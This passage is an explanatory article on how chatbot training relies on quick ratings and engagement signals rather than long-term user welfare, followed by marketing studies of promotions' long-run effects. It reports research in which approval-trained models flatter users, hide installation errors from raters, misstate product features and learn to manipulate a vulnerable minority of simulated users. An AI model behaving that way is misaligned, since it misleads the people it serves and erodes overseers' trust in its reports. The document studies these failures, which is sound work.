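# Short-term feedback and long-term user welfare in training AI chatbots

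## What do developers measure when they choose between chatbot replies?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time, based on how probable each possible next piece is. Training on a vast body of text gives the model its fluency and most of its knowledge, but doesn't determine which of many possible replies a person should get. To decide that, developers then collect people's judgments of replies and records of what users do, and adjust the model toward replies that score well.

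Developers get most of their measurements soon after a chatbot replies: a rater picks the better of two replies, a user taps a thumbs-up, or a log records that the user came back that evening. A reply's effect on the user can take much longer to show, as when advice about a quarrel turns out badly months later. The *horizon* is the time between a reply and the last consequence that counts in judging it. Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that today's horizons are too short. Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend, and they use "alignment myopia" to mean a "narrow focus on immediate preferences, and insufficient attention to longer-term consequences".

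### From base model to release

Developers start with a base model, which can only continue text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training gave only his name and dates of office.

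Supervised examples account for much of that difference. Developers train the model to imitate good replies to prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe ChatGPT inherited. It used about 13,000 prompts, with replies written by hired labelers. One later recipe that Lambert describes uses about a million examples, most of them machine-written.

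Developers also ask raters to compare replies. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the writer wanted. For a while, Ouyang and colleagues also had them mark replies as potentially harmful. The team dropped this question because the contractors couldn't see the later consequences of a reply and had to speculate too much about how someone would use it.

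People cannot rate every reply during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs of replies that people compared.

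Developers no longer reward only human preference in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and fit with the company's published rules of behavior alongside helpfulness and whether users like a reply. Developers also train on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and on material generated from written principles. However, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes human feedback as still central. The newer methods do not necessarily measure long-term effects either. A checkable task ends when a program confirms the answer, and Denton and colleagues observe that training from principles still mostly judges replies one at a time.

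Before releasing a new model, developers run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model while others keep the old one. OpenAI runs its tests on a small number of users, after automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on trials by staff. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the results look good, OpenAI usually releases the model to everyone.

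### Where the formulas stop

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two replies A and B, it gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here r(x, A) is the score that the reward model gives to reply A, and exp is the exponential function, which makes any score positive. The probability that A is chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until the replies that people actually chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

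The measurement ends when the rater chooses a reply, but the rater can still consider long-term effects. For example, a nurse comparing two replies about chest pain will prefer the one more likely to keep the patient alive, so the score reflects the nurse's prediction of what will happen. If advice that raters liked turns out badly six months later, the procedure doesn't feed that result back to the reward model.

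The second formula states what reinforcement learning tries to make as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the model in training, and π₀ for the model at the start of this stage. The average is over prompts x from a dataset and the replies y that π writes to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for replies differ, and is zero when they are identical. The developer sets β, which determines how heavily training penalizes this difference.

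Developers include the penalty because a reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly. If a chatbot is trained too hard to raise the reward model's scores, it starts giving odd replies that score well but that no person would choose, a failure that Lambert discusses as over-optimization. The penalty limits this failure, but it protects much less against a reward model that predicts quite accurately what people like now when that is bad for them.

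In general, a reinforcement learning agent takes many actions and tries to maximize a sum of rewards over T steps, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A γ near 1 gives rewards in the distant future almost full weight. RLHF usually sets γ to exactly 1, but it also usually sets T to 1, so the episode is one prompt and one reply, and there are no later rewards to weight. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same arrangement for InstructGPT, in which the reward model scores the reply and the episode ends. Lambert notes that developers can treat a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, though even that would normally end with the conversation.

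### Signals from seconds to months

Besides collecting ratings, developers track how people use the product. *Engagement* is how much people use it, measured in messages, minutes or sessions. *Retention* is the share of users who still use it after a given time, and *churn* is the share who have stopped.

Some developers measure how users react to single replies. Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the "love" reactions that users of Meta AI can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which a tenth had the reaction. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew because the model flattered users.

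A slightly later signal is whether the user keeps talking. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would send another message within ten minutes. It used those predictions to help pick training examples, but not as a direct reward, because they proved too easy to exploit.

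Meta then tested each new version in a seven-day A/B test, using two measures of engagement. "Breadth" is the average share of time intervals during the test in which a user was active. "Depth" is the average amount of use among people who used the product. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement, the best by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Because depth leaves out anyone who stayed away, a model that drove away its lightest users would score higher on it.

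Some developers also measure whether users return. At Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, predict whether a user will be back within six hours and use the prediction to rank candidate models before an A/B test, not as a training reward. At Slingshot AI, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, train the mental-health chatbot Ash on a weighted mix of predicted user behavior that includes return within days, along with signs such as the user gaining an insight or complaining. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it watches daily, weekly and monthly return in preference to time spent, but does not present these figures as a training reward.

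| Signal | Arrives after | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between replies | Seconds to minutes | Training reward | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Thumbs-up or "love" reaction | Seconds to minutes | Training reward, or help in picking training examples | Han and colleagues; Nie and colleagues |
| Length of conversation: whether the user goes on | Minutes | Help in picking training examples | Nie and colleagues |
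| Return the same day | Hours | Ranking of candidates before A/B tests | Li and colleagues |
| Return within days | Days | Part of the training signal for one chatbot | Zhu and colleagues |
| Breadth and depth of use | A week | Release decisions | Nie and colleagues |
| Retention | Weeks to months | Company monitoring | OpenAI |
| Well-being | Months | Outside research, which rarely reaches training | Denton and colleagues |

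The table covers only what companies have chosen to publish, and the leading ones do not release full details of their training. In most of the published cases, the later a signal arrives, the less it directly shapes the model.

Developers use short-term measures in large part because they are easier to collect. For Zhu and colleagues, a natural outcome to aim for would be the change in a user's score on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire for symptoms of depression. They judge it unmeasurable at their scale because surveys burden users and the people who drop out differ from those who stay, whereas software automatically logs each time a user returns. Short-term measures are also faster. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, so a six-month study of any one version would have ended after the company had replaced it.

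Feedback collected later is also not necessarily a better measure of user welfare. Monthly retention covers a long period, but it only measures whether people keep using the chatbot. A person may return every month because the chatbot helps or because they no longer feel able to manage without it.

### What "user welfare" can mean

User welfare is how well a person's life goes, and researchers who measure it mean at least three different things by it. The first is felt well-being, meaning mood, loneliness or symptoms, which they can ask about directly or through validated scales like the PHQ-9. The second is the person's considered preferences, or what they would endorse if they knew the facts and had reflected. The third is the person's abilities and relationships, such as whether they can still write a report without help or keep up a friendship.

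These can differ in a single case. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, write personal messages for them, which they then sent. The users may well have been relieved to have the words ready. Some later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me", so the replies failed by the standard of considered preference. A transcript cannot show whether these users also became worse at speaking for themselves.

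The same paper excludes loss of skill from its definition of disempowerment on principle. It calls an interaction disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS does not qualify, because nothing the person cares about has suffered. A researcher who counted abilities as part of welfare would at least record this as a loss.

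How developers define user welfare can determine whether they judge a chatbot to be helping or harming its users. The definition also affects how long they must wait for evidence, since a mood survey can detect a change the same evening, while a lost skill may go unnoticed until the user no longer has the chatbot's help. Developers can't avoid choosing a definition by relying on users' approval. In feedback that users submitted on Claude, Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user.

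### The case for myopia, and its gap

Denton and colleagues use a broad notion of welfare with four facets. For each they set a benefit that quick signals readily pick up against a cost that builds with repeated use:

- Cognitive capacity: less mental effort and faster work now, weaker critical thinking and recall later.
- Social health: company and advice now, less practice with the friction of human relationships later.
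- Affective well-being: comfort now, emotional dependence later.
- Identity and agency: confidence and room for self-expression now, less trust in one's own judgment later.

They claim that training on immediate satisfaction rewards the first half of each pair and misses the second. They do not claim that the two halves always conflict, and they cite cases in which carefully designed chatbots helped people learn or eased loneliness. They also say that the model behaviors this training encourages are not the only causes of these harms. In their account, training can worsen the risks or enable them, and it is one of several points where someone could intervene.

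That caveat matters a lot because the paper synthesizes other people's studies, many of which concern AI use in general. One followed cancer specialists for a year and found that their productivity rose early on, but their expertise gradually eroded. Specialists who hand part of their work to a capable machine may lose practice at it no matter how the developer trained the machine. The findings on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, are more relevant to the charge. Training on human approval is known to encourage sycophancy, and Denton and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. The most direct test would be to spend months following users of two chatbots that differ only in whether they were trained on short-term or long-term feedback.

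## Why can a reply that pleases now cost the user later?

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister and asks whether she was in the right. The chatbot could flatter her by saying that she was, or say frankly that her sister also had reason to be hurt. She will probably enjoy the flattering reply more, but if it keeps her from making up with her sister, she may be slightly worse off every week from then on. A developer who judges replies by how she feels that evening will favor flattery, while one who follows her for long enough will not. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how long the developer could need to follow her.

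### Seven weeks after a flattering reply

Take user welfare here to mean the woman's satisfaction with her life, on a scale where a point in one week counts the same as a point in another. The flattering reply beats the frank one by 0.2 points at once and loses 0.03 points in each later week. After n weeks, its total lead is:

0.2 − 0.03 × n

| Weeks followed | Lead of the flattering reply |
|---|---|
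| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.02 |
| 7 | −0.01 |

The flattering reply ranks higher until week seven, when the ranking reverses. It would therefore win an A/B test lasting seven days or a month, even if the test measured the user's welfare perfectly.

A developer might also give later weeks less weight by applying the discount factor γ once a week. Over all future weeks, the flattering reply's lead then comes to:

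0.2 − 0.03 × γ / (1 − γ)

This is zero when γ is 0.2 / 0.23, or about 0.87. With a γ of 0.9, the losses eventually add up to 0.27, and the ranking reverses in week 13. With a γ of 0.8, they never exceed 0.12, so the flattering reply always stays ahead. Few people would knowingly discount their own lives as steeply as a factor of 0.87 does. The weight halves about every five weeks, and a week one year away counts for less than a thousandth of the present one.

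The example assumes that the weekly loss never shrinks. If the loss started at 0.03 points and shrank by more than 15% a week, the total would never reach 0.2, and the flattering reply would be better for her over any period. The example also assumes that a single reply can affect someone for weeks, which is more plausible for a habit of getting such replies. If she gets a flattering reply every week and the losses add up, then seven weeks after the first, the newest reply still gives her 0.2 points, but the losses from the seven earlier ones total 0.21. She is then worse off that week than if every reply had been frank, even though each new one pleases her more than a frank one would.

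If the user foresaw the losses, she could prefer the frank reply immediately, and the developer would not have to wait. A quick rating may still misstate the total for five reasons.

### The facts arrive after the rating

Users often rate advice before they learn whether it was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated customer who wants a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of the three televisions on offer had it, when none did. A real customer would discover this at home, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome and show it to the rater before asking for a rating.

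Real user ratings of Claude fit this explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that thumbs-up rates were well below average in conversations where users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, which they often regretted. The rates were above average where users had adopted false beliefs, apparently because these users hadn't noticed anything was wrong. The comparison is partly circular because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify the first group.

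In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result about raters who see only part of what a system did. Let G be the true value of everything the system did during a task, and G_obs the value a rater would expect after seeing only the visible part. Raters can reward only what they see or guess, so RLHF trains the system to raise G_obs.

Now compare the trained system with an ideal one that achieves the highest possible G. If neither is also best by the other's standard, the trained system has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G. The gap between what raters expect and what they get has therefore moved in the system's favor, which can happen in two ways:

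- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the trained system's work more than they would overestimate the ideal system's.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate its work less, but the system pays for this with worse real performance, for example by spending effort on displaying its work.

The theorem states that at least one of these must occur, provided that the same events always produce the same visible record.

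In examples from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. When an installation fails, the assistant can suppress the error message, so the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried. Unless the rater is suspicious enough, they prefer a log with no message to one with an error, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a rater who is too suspicious that the assistant skipped it rewards long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues fixed the behavior in three of four small simulations by building the rater's beliefs into the training, but this required knowing exactly what the rater believed.

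Raters cannot see a consequence that has not happened yet, just as they cannot see work done in the background, so they have to guess at it. Advice may be harder to judge than a log of background work, because the chatbot that recommends a television also supplies the description the customer has to guess from.

### In the moment and on reflection

People also do things they would not choose after thinking about it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode, whose validating replies keep people talking even if they delay real progress.

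Shirali builds on a model of social media by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In their model each user has two decision systems: system 1 is impulsive, and system 2 thinks ahead. Applied to a chatbot, it works like this:

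1. System 2 decides whether to start a conversation, based on how it expects the whole conversation to go.
2. Each exchange is worth v to system 2 while it still has an interest in the conversation. After each exchange, it keeps that interest with probability q.
3. Each exchange also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
4. After each exchange, system 1 wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The user then continues automatically. System 2 can end the conversation only when system 1 has no such urge.

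Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so welfare here means what the person would endorse on reflection. The averages are:

exchanges = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the conversation that system 2 wants. The second covers the overrun, in which the user gains nothing and loses W each time. Setting v to 3 and W to 1 gives these results:

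| Chatbot | p | q | Exchanges | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| More tempting still | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Useful for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

The last two chatbots both get five exchanges per conversation, but one leaves the user ten times better off than the other. A developer who sees only conversation length can't tell them apart. If the developer of the tempting chatbot raises p further, use keeps growing until p reaches 0.8, where welfare is zero. Beyond that point, system 2 expects a loss and stops opening the chatbot, so use collapses.

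The harm in this model comes from treating use as evidence of what people want. Removing the profit motive would not prevent it, because the developer already wants only to make users happy. More tempting replies can increase both use and welfare, up to a point, if they are also more valuable. Use can also grow faster than welfare without any temptation, when a chatbot holds the user's interest for longer but gives less value per exchange, for instance by spreading a short answer over ten messages.

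Users can push back to some extent. In Shirali's version, the user can refuse to engage with tempting replies until the algorithm offers something better. If the affirming mode holds people for 20 minutes on average and a more challenging mode for ten, an algorithm that maximizes use does better with the challenging mode once the user accepts the affirming one less than half the time. Each refusal means giving up something now, so refusing is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that they don't need to look nearly as far ahead if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval.

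Both papers are theoretical, but people do seem to choose chatbots partly for how a conversation feels. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabeled. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

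Some raters may have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot when asked for a rating. In two RLHF datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. When raters make up their answers, giving them time to reflect may not reveal a preference they already had.

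### Pleasure that wears off

A chatbot that opens every reply with warm praise may cheer the user up the first time, but by the fiftieth the user may skip the praise. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite psychological research on such habituation to argue that a chatbot trained to give momentary boosts may not improve anyone's life for long.

A fading benefit doesn't by itself leave the user worse off than before, but it can make a first impression a poor guide to the total. Suppose praise adds 0.2 points in the first week and 20% less each week than the week before. Multiplying the first week by 52 predicts 10.4 points over a year, but the true total never exceeds 1. A plainer chatbot that added a steady 0.03 points a week would reach 1.56 points in a year. A rater who sees each style only once can't detect this difference, because they measure only the first impression.

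People may also keep coming back to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials in which chatbots built to seek relationships became less enjoyable over four weeks, while users' intention to seek AI companionship grew. Not every pleasant feeling fades, though. Participants who talked to Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering chatbot for three weeks felt increasingly understood by it.

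### Help that changes the user

A rating reflects how well a reply serves the user today, but repeated help can change what the user is able or inclined to do. In the message-writing conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some users relied on Claude for 50 or more exchanges, returning each time to ask what to say next. Claude even told them how many hours to wait before sending. Each message may have been better than what the user would have written, but a person who never writes their own gets no practice. The same concern applies to professional skills.

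Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a flattering or neutral chatbot, then asked how they expected it to go if they talked about the problem with a friend, partner or relative. After flattery, people expected to need slightly more effort to be understood and felt less need to have the talk. In a separate three-week study, people assigned to the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those assigned to the neutral one. They did not spend less time with others, so flattery seems to have made that time less satisfying.

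The woman who quarreled with her sister might therefore rate the chatbot more highly over time partly because talking to her sister has become less appealing. Her higher ratings would then make a harm look like a benefit. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) reports a related shift, in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person for the next such conversation. In those experiments they chose immediately afterwards, so the shift may have been temporary.

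To detect such a change, a developer needs to compare users with similar people who did not get the same help. Asking the users, even a year later, may only show what they have become used to.

### Who gives the ratings

The people who rate a chatbot's replies often don't bear the consequences. For example, a chatbot may advise someone to put all their spare cash into paying off a loan early. This may suit a person with savings, but someone who has no savings may then be unable to pay for an emergency.

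Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model rate the safety of health and finance advice from three leading chatbots. Without any information about the user, the model rated the advice 5 out of 7, or safe. Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with debts, poor health and little support, it rated the same advice 3, or somewhat unsafe. The team did not formally check the model's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. A hired rater who sees only a prompt and two replies also lacks information about the user's circumstances. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that developers rely heavily on crowdworkers, and it identifies relatively few datasets with a representative mix of raters.

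A different problem with user ratings is that few users give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google, rated about 0.6% of turns over nine weeks. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that such ratings come mainly from people who are delighted or, more often, annoyed. When they simulated this pattern on a dataset with known quality scores, the average feedback score was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Because annoyed users respond more, this bias can make a chatbot look worse than it is.

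An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Collecting feedback later would not solve the problem of unrepresentative raters, since a survey after six months could still miss the people who were harmed.

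### When a quick rating is enough

For many requests, a reply that pleases the user now also serves them later. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol needs the right number, and someone who asks for a program to sort addresses needs one that works. Anderson and colleagues, who want companies to offer an optional chatbot mode trained for long-term well-being, accept that immediate judgments work well for instructions, clear explanations and working code. Here a quick rating is cheaper to collect than a delayed one and usually more accurate. Six months later, the user's satisfaction also depends on their job, their health and hundreds of other conversations, so a developer would struggle to detect the effect of one reply.

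There is mathematical support for trusting such ratings. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if raters see everything relevant and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, enough comparisons reveal the true value of every outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behavior is best. Taken with the five causes, this suggests that a developer can rely on a quick rating when:

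- The rater can check everything that matters at the time. A program that runs may not qualify if it has a security flaw that nobody has tested for.
- The user would make the same choice on reflection.
- The benefit does not depend on novelty.
- Repeated help does not weaken abilities or relationships that the user will want later. The same working program may meet this condition for an engineer in a hurry and fail it for a student who is learning to code.
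- The raters resemble the people affected, or the reply is equally good for everyone.

Usage is a less direct signal than a rating, and Kleinberg and colleagues give narrower conditions for trusting it. Nothing on offer should be very moreish, and everything should have roughly equal value. In their model, suppose moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.05, value (v) always stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best conversation for the user lasts two exchanges. A developer who maximizes usage then lowers the user's welfare by at most about 0.56 points, out of roughly 4.

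Developers can't observe p directly, but they can look for signs of it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a sample of users how much time they want to spend and comparing that with how much they actually spend. Developers can also check whether changes that increase use also raise satisfaction in surveys. If satisfaction rises with the length of a session and then falls, the product is probably valuable but too hard to stop using.

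## What did marketing learn by following customers after a promotion?

The earlier example, in which the flattering reply fell behind after seven weeks, used invented numbers. Marketing researchers have real data on a similar problem. A discount raises sales this week, but it may also lead customers to stock up, expect low prices or wait for the next sale, and a shop that counts only this week's sales will miss these effects. Several companies have therefore let researchers offer different deals to randomly chosen customers and track what they did afterward, in some cases for more than two years. These experiments measure how much customers are worth to the firm, which differs from user welfare because someone who learns to shop more cheaply may gain at the firm's expense.

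### What a customer is worth

To put early and late income on one scale, marketers use customer lifetime value, the discounted profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship. In the simplest version, each customer brings in a constant margin m every month, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving them. A fraction r of customers stays from one month to the next, and the firm discounts future money at a monthly rate d. A payment due in t months is then worth m × (r / (1 + d))^t today. Adding up all the payments, starting with one made now, gives:

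lifetime value = m(1 + d) / (1 + d − r)

The ratio r / (1 + d) gives later periods less weight, like the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning, but it also accounts for the chance that the customer has left.

Suppose a subscription earns $10 a month, 95% of subscribers stay each month, and the monthly discount rate is 1%. A subscriber is worth 10 × 1.01 / 0.06, or about $168. If the company adopts a tactic, such as a pushier upgrade screen, that raises earnings to $11 a month but cuts retention to 93%, a subscriber is worth 11 × 1.01 / 0.08, or about $139.

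The tactic would look good for most of a year. Across everyone who subscribed at the start, it brings in more money in each of the first five months, and its running total stays ahead until the twelfth payment. The company could also easily miss the damage in a small test, because a fall in retention from 95% to 94.4% is enough to cancel a 10% gain in margin.

The formula assumes that margin and retention are constant. If a discount changes what customers buy a year later, the firm can only find out by tracking their purchases over that time.

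### Two catalogs and 28 months of orders

Anderson and Simester (2004), in *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers*, ran three experiments with a mail-order company. The company sold about 450 products that, like books or software, people used for a long time and rarely bought more than once. Customers who kept buying waited an average of 48 weeks between purchases, so a test lasting a few weeks would have missed most of their later orders.

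For each experiment the company printed two versions of a catalog, identical except for the sale prices of some products. Both versions showed these products as discounted, one by roughly 30% and the other by roughly 60%. The company chose at random who got which version. Afterwards it sent both groups of buyers the same catalogs, so differences in their later orders could not come from differences in later offers.

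The first experiment covered 56,466 customers who had bought from the company before. In the deep-discount version, 36 of the 86 products were about 40% cheaper than in the other.

| | Shallow discounts | Deep discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Customers mailed | 37,758 | 18,708 |
| Share who bought from the test catalog | 2.02% | 3.19% |
| Items per buyer from the test catalog | 1.59 | 2.14 |
| Items per buyer over the next 28 months | 7.67 | 6.89 |
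| Average price of those later items | $95.51 | $84.86 |
| Later revenue per buyer | $733.50 | $584.68 |

In the test catalog, the deep discounts brought in roughly $5,400 per thousand catalogs mailed, against $4,000, so a manager who looked only at that catalog would have preferred them. But over the next 28 months, the deep-discount buyers spent 20% less per person. About half of that gap came from buying fewer items and half from buying cheaper ones.

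New customers behaved differently. In the second experiment, the company mailed short catalogs to about 297,000 households that had never bought from it, using addresses rented from other firms. Deep discounts nearly doubled the share who bought, from 0.20% to 0.38%. Over the next two years, deep-discount buyers ordered an average of 1.82 items and shallow-discount buyers 1.59. That difference was only marginally significant, so Anderson and Simester repeated the experiment with about 245,000 other households. This time the averages were 1.33 and 0.99, respectively, and the difference was clearly significant.

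The catalogs for new customers were much shorter, which might have explained the reversal. But the company had also sent the long catalog to a few thousand people who had requested one but never bought anything. Among the 93 who ordered from it, those offered deep discounts again went on to buy slightly more, 3.30 items against 3.00. The group is too small to prove much by itself, but it suggests that the reversal had more to do with the type of customer than with the length of the catalog.

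### Who took the offer?

The 20% gap among established customers comes from comparing only people who bought from the test catalog, and the two versions attracted different buyers. Before the test, the two groups that received the catalogs were alike, with customers in each averaging 2.19 past orders. Among those who then bought, the average was 5.58 past orders in the shallow-discount group and 4.66 in the deep-discount group. Deep discounts had drawn in people who were less attached to the company. Such people tend to buy less later in any case, so the gap does not mean that deep discounts made anyone spend 20% less.

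The deep discount could have lowered average later spending just by drawing in extra buyers who spend less. Of the 18,708 customers who got the deep-discount catalog, about 377 would have bought if they had been offered shallow discounts. In fact 597 bought, or 220 more. If the discount changed nobody's later behavior, and the 377 went on to spend an average of $733.50 like buyers in the shallow-discount group, the average for all 597 would still fall to $584.68 if the extra 220 spent about $330 each. That is quite plausible, since shallow-discount buyers with only one or two past orders, none of them recent, later bought an average of 2.45 items, worth roughly $230 at the average price.

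Selection is one of four explanations that Anderson and Simester tested. Another is forward buying, in which customers use a sale to buy what they would otherwise have bought later. Forward buying would make orders dip for a while and then recover. Established customers who had bought at deep discounts ordered 13% fewer items than the comparison group in the first year and 8% fewer after that. The drop and partial recovery fit forward buying, but it can't explain why a gap remained after a year or why new customers bought more.

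Anderson and Simester favor learning as the explanation for the new customers' behavior. People with little experience of a company may take a low price as a sign that its future prices will also be low, or that it is confident enough in its products to count on repeat business. Established customers already know what to expect. This explanation also predicts a difference among established customers, which the data show. Those with only one or two past orders, none recent, later ordered 30% more items if they had bought at deep discounts, while the other established customers ordered 5% to 7% fewer.

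The fourth explanation is deal sensitivity, meaning that a big discount may make people less willing to pay full price afterwards. Established customers who had bought at deep discounts later chose more sale items. The shift toward cheaper items was largest among people who used to pay the highest prices, as one would expect if the discount had changed their idea of a fair price.

To separate these effects, Anderson and Simester fitted several statistical models to the established customers' later orders. They accounted for forward buying by leaving out the first year, and for selection by controlling for how recently and how often each person had bought before the test, and how expensive those purchases were.

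| What the model allows for | Difference in later items, deep minus shallow |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −10.8% |
| Forward buying | −8.3% |
| Selection | −1.4% |
| Both | +1.3% |

The last two figures are too close to zero to distinguish from no effect, so most of the apparent loss of orders reflected which customers had responded to the discount. In contrast, allowing for selection only reduced the fall in prices from $12.55 to $10.75 per item, and the fall was about $15 among customers who had previously bought expensive items. The increase among infrequent customers also remained after this adjustment, at about 26%.

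The company's records limit these controls, since two people with the same order history may differ in how much they like its products. New customers had no order history. But selection would probably have reduced their later purchases, because a deep discount should attract less interested people, and they still bought more later.

### The customers who stayed away

An analysis of buyers also leaves out anyone the catalog put off. Anderson and Simester (2010), in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, examined this problem in a 28-month experiment with over 50,000 customers, which was apparently the same experiment. Customers who had bought a product and later saw the company selling it at a lower price went on to buy less from the company. The effect was largest among its most valuable customers, whose purchases had been the most recent and the most expensive.

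TIME reported that among customers who had previously paid full price, those who got the deep-discount catalog placed nearly 15% fewer orders than those who got the shallow-discount one. In the deep-discount group, 34% ordered nothing, compared with 27% in the other group. This comparison is much less open to selection bias because it groups customers by what they had paid before the test, not by whether they took the offer. In their 2010 paper, Anderson and Simester estimated that the company lost over $90 in revenue from each of its most valuable customers and about $155,000 in profit. They found the same pattern at a second firm that sold a different kind of product.

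So the discount drove away some good customers, even though selection explained most of the drop in orders among buyers. Many of the offended customers probably bought nothing from the test catalog, so a study of its buyers would not have included them.

In a field experiment, Anderson, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (*Dynamics of Retail Advertising*, 2009) found that a retailer's current advertising affected its future sales, and that the long-run effect may be negative among its best customers. Their explanation is that advertising can win purchases from other brands, but can also bring forward purchases that customers would have made from the retailer anyway.

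### Why the supermarket studies disagree

Researchers who study groceries have much longer records, but they mostly had to work with discounts that shops and manufacturers had chosen for their own reasons. Their results point in different directions:

- **Negative:** Mela, Gupta and Lehmann (1997), in *The Long-Term Impact of Promotion and Advertising on Consumer Brand Choice*, used more than eight years of household purchases of one type of packaged product. Anderson and Simester count it among the studies in which promotions made shoppers more sensitive to prices or deals.
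- **Negative, but smaller than the first gain:** Jedidi, Mela and Gupta (1999), in *Managing Advertising and Promotion for Long-Run Profitability*, estimated that the long-term loss of sales was about two-fifths of the short-term gain. A promotion that sold 100 extra packs at first would thus lose about 40 later. Sales still rise overall, but the brand has given up margin to get them, and in simulations more promotion was unprofitable for every brand.
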